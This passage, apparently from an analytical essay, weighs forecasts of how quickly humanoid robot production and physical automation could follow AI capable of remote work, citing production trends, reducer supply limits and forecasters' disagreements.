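| 9 months | 102,000 | 256,000 | 1.6 million |
| 12 months | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |

If the doubling time slows from six months to nine, projected output for 2030 falls by a factor of ten. Denain and Rivière consider the six-month trend unreliable, because doubling is easy when production starts from almost nothing. They also think most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. That demand will run out well before production reaches 16 million a year. Robots that can do real jobs would create new demand, but the forecast would then depend on when the software becomes good enough, and the production trend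 was supposed to help predict that.

Parts are another limit, and the scarcest are high-precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Even if all current output of the scarcest types went into humanoids, it would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. The six-month trend would pass that number in 2028. Suppliers can expand, and Denain and Rivière expect enough reducers for roughly 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by 2030 without a sudden rush to expand.

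To make the arithmetic concrete, they also suppose that robots become extremely useful and demand explodes at the end of 2027. In that case, a production rate of 1.5–3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable to them, 5–10 million seems plausible, and more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. The simple extrapolation to 16.4 million is therefore slightly above what they consider likely even with a huge surge in demand. Their estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't yet help much to build other robots.

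How much this matters depends on the milestone. A company needs only a few good robots to show that a robot can do a plumber's job, and manufacturers already make far more than that. But Lee thinks replacing human labour would take 100 million to a billion robots, and that reaching that number would take 10 to 20 years from the first good prototype. If production kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would have made 100 million humanoids by early 2032, or by late 2034 if it doubled every nine months. Lee accepts that production growth is fairly predictable once it has properly started, but he doesn't think it has, because today's humanoids aren't the product that people would want in such numbers.

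### Would AI that does research shorten the lag?

The strongest reason to expect a short lag is that robotics is partly remote work. An AI that can do nearly every remote job can write robot control software, design hands, run simulations and plan factories. Planned Obsolescence argues that by the end of an AI-driven speed-up in research, AI systems would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill, such as controlling a robot. If so, the shortage of touch data would matter much less, and most of the remaining work would be manufacturing and deploying enough robots.

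Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that physical automation will speed up, but starting after the acceleration in AI research and going more slowly at first. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, so a research AI that can't tighten a bolt on a test robot can tell a technician to do it. Fully automated robot factories come next.

Kokotajlo makes the most extreme forecast, a robot economy "in months", and expects car factories to play a large part. Figures from Denain and Rivière make this somewhat more plausible. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8–10 months, and a humanoid factory would probably produce about as many robots per square foot as a car factory produces cars. But a conversion could start only once someone had a robot design worth building, and the 8–10 months don't include expanding the other factories that would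 have to supply the reducers.

In the 2023 debate, Cotra and Erdil accused Kokotajlo of leaving too little room for things to take longer than expected. He replied in Habryka's post that such delays mostly affect forecasts built on a series of imagined steps, not those that extrapolate a trend. His forecast of a robot economy growing out of converted car factories is built on imagined steps, so by his own rule it should include a generous allowance for delay.

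Some steps are also hard to speed up. A designer that thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait to find out whether a motor lasts a year. Engineers can shorten such tests by running many motors at once under heavy loads, but these tests don't reveal every way a robot might fail in a wet basement. Lee thinks sufficiently smart AI would probably find a solution eventually, though it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

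The lag between remote and physical work also depends on when AI can automate research. Cotra expects AI that is very good at AI research to arrive before AI with a person's all-round ability to learn. If she is right, research AI could be improving robots for some years before AI can replace 99% of remote jobs, and the remaining lag would be even shorter. But if original robotics research is in the other 1%, AI could reach the remote-work milestone without being able to do that research, and the milestone would then do much less to speed up robots.

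### What each side would have to show

Someone who expects a lag of a few years or less has to show that robot bodies aren't the main problem. Teleoperation is a fairly cheap way to test this. For example, a good plumber could try to repair a sink by controlling a humanoid robot from another room. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, since that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. She says she would push back her date for the robot path if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

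She also wants someone to count the people AI depends on. She guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, from miners to chip workers. If her ten-year forecast is on track, that number should start to fall within a few years. Lee expects it to remain high because the last 1% of the work is scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile still needs a person for one task, that person has to be in Chile.

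Lee would change his mind if he saw rapid growth in cheap, easily repaired humanoids, even ones with bad hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. If companies instead buy mostly robot arms bolted to the floor, he will take it as a sign that people remain essential. Those purchases would be weaker evidence about AGI than about self-sufficiency, because a factory owner who buys a robot arm and hires a helper has found the cheapest way to do the job, which doesn't show that nobody could build a robot to do all of it.

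To defend a lag of decades for capability alone, Lee would need evidence that hardware improves slowly even when AI does much of the engineering. Sidewalk robots and Waymo aren't such evidence, because their engineers didn't have AI that could do most of their work. Kokotajlo's claim is also untested, because it depends on how fast robotics would advance with superintelligent help, which nobody has seen.
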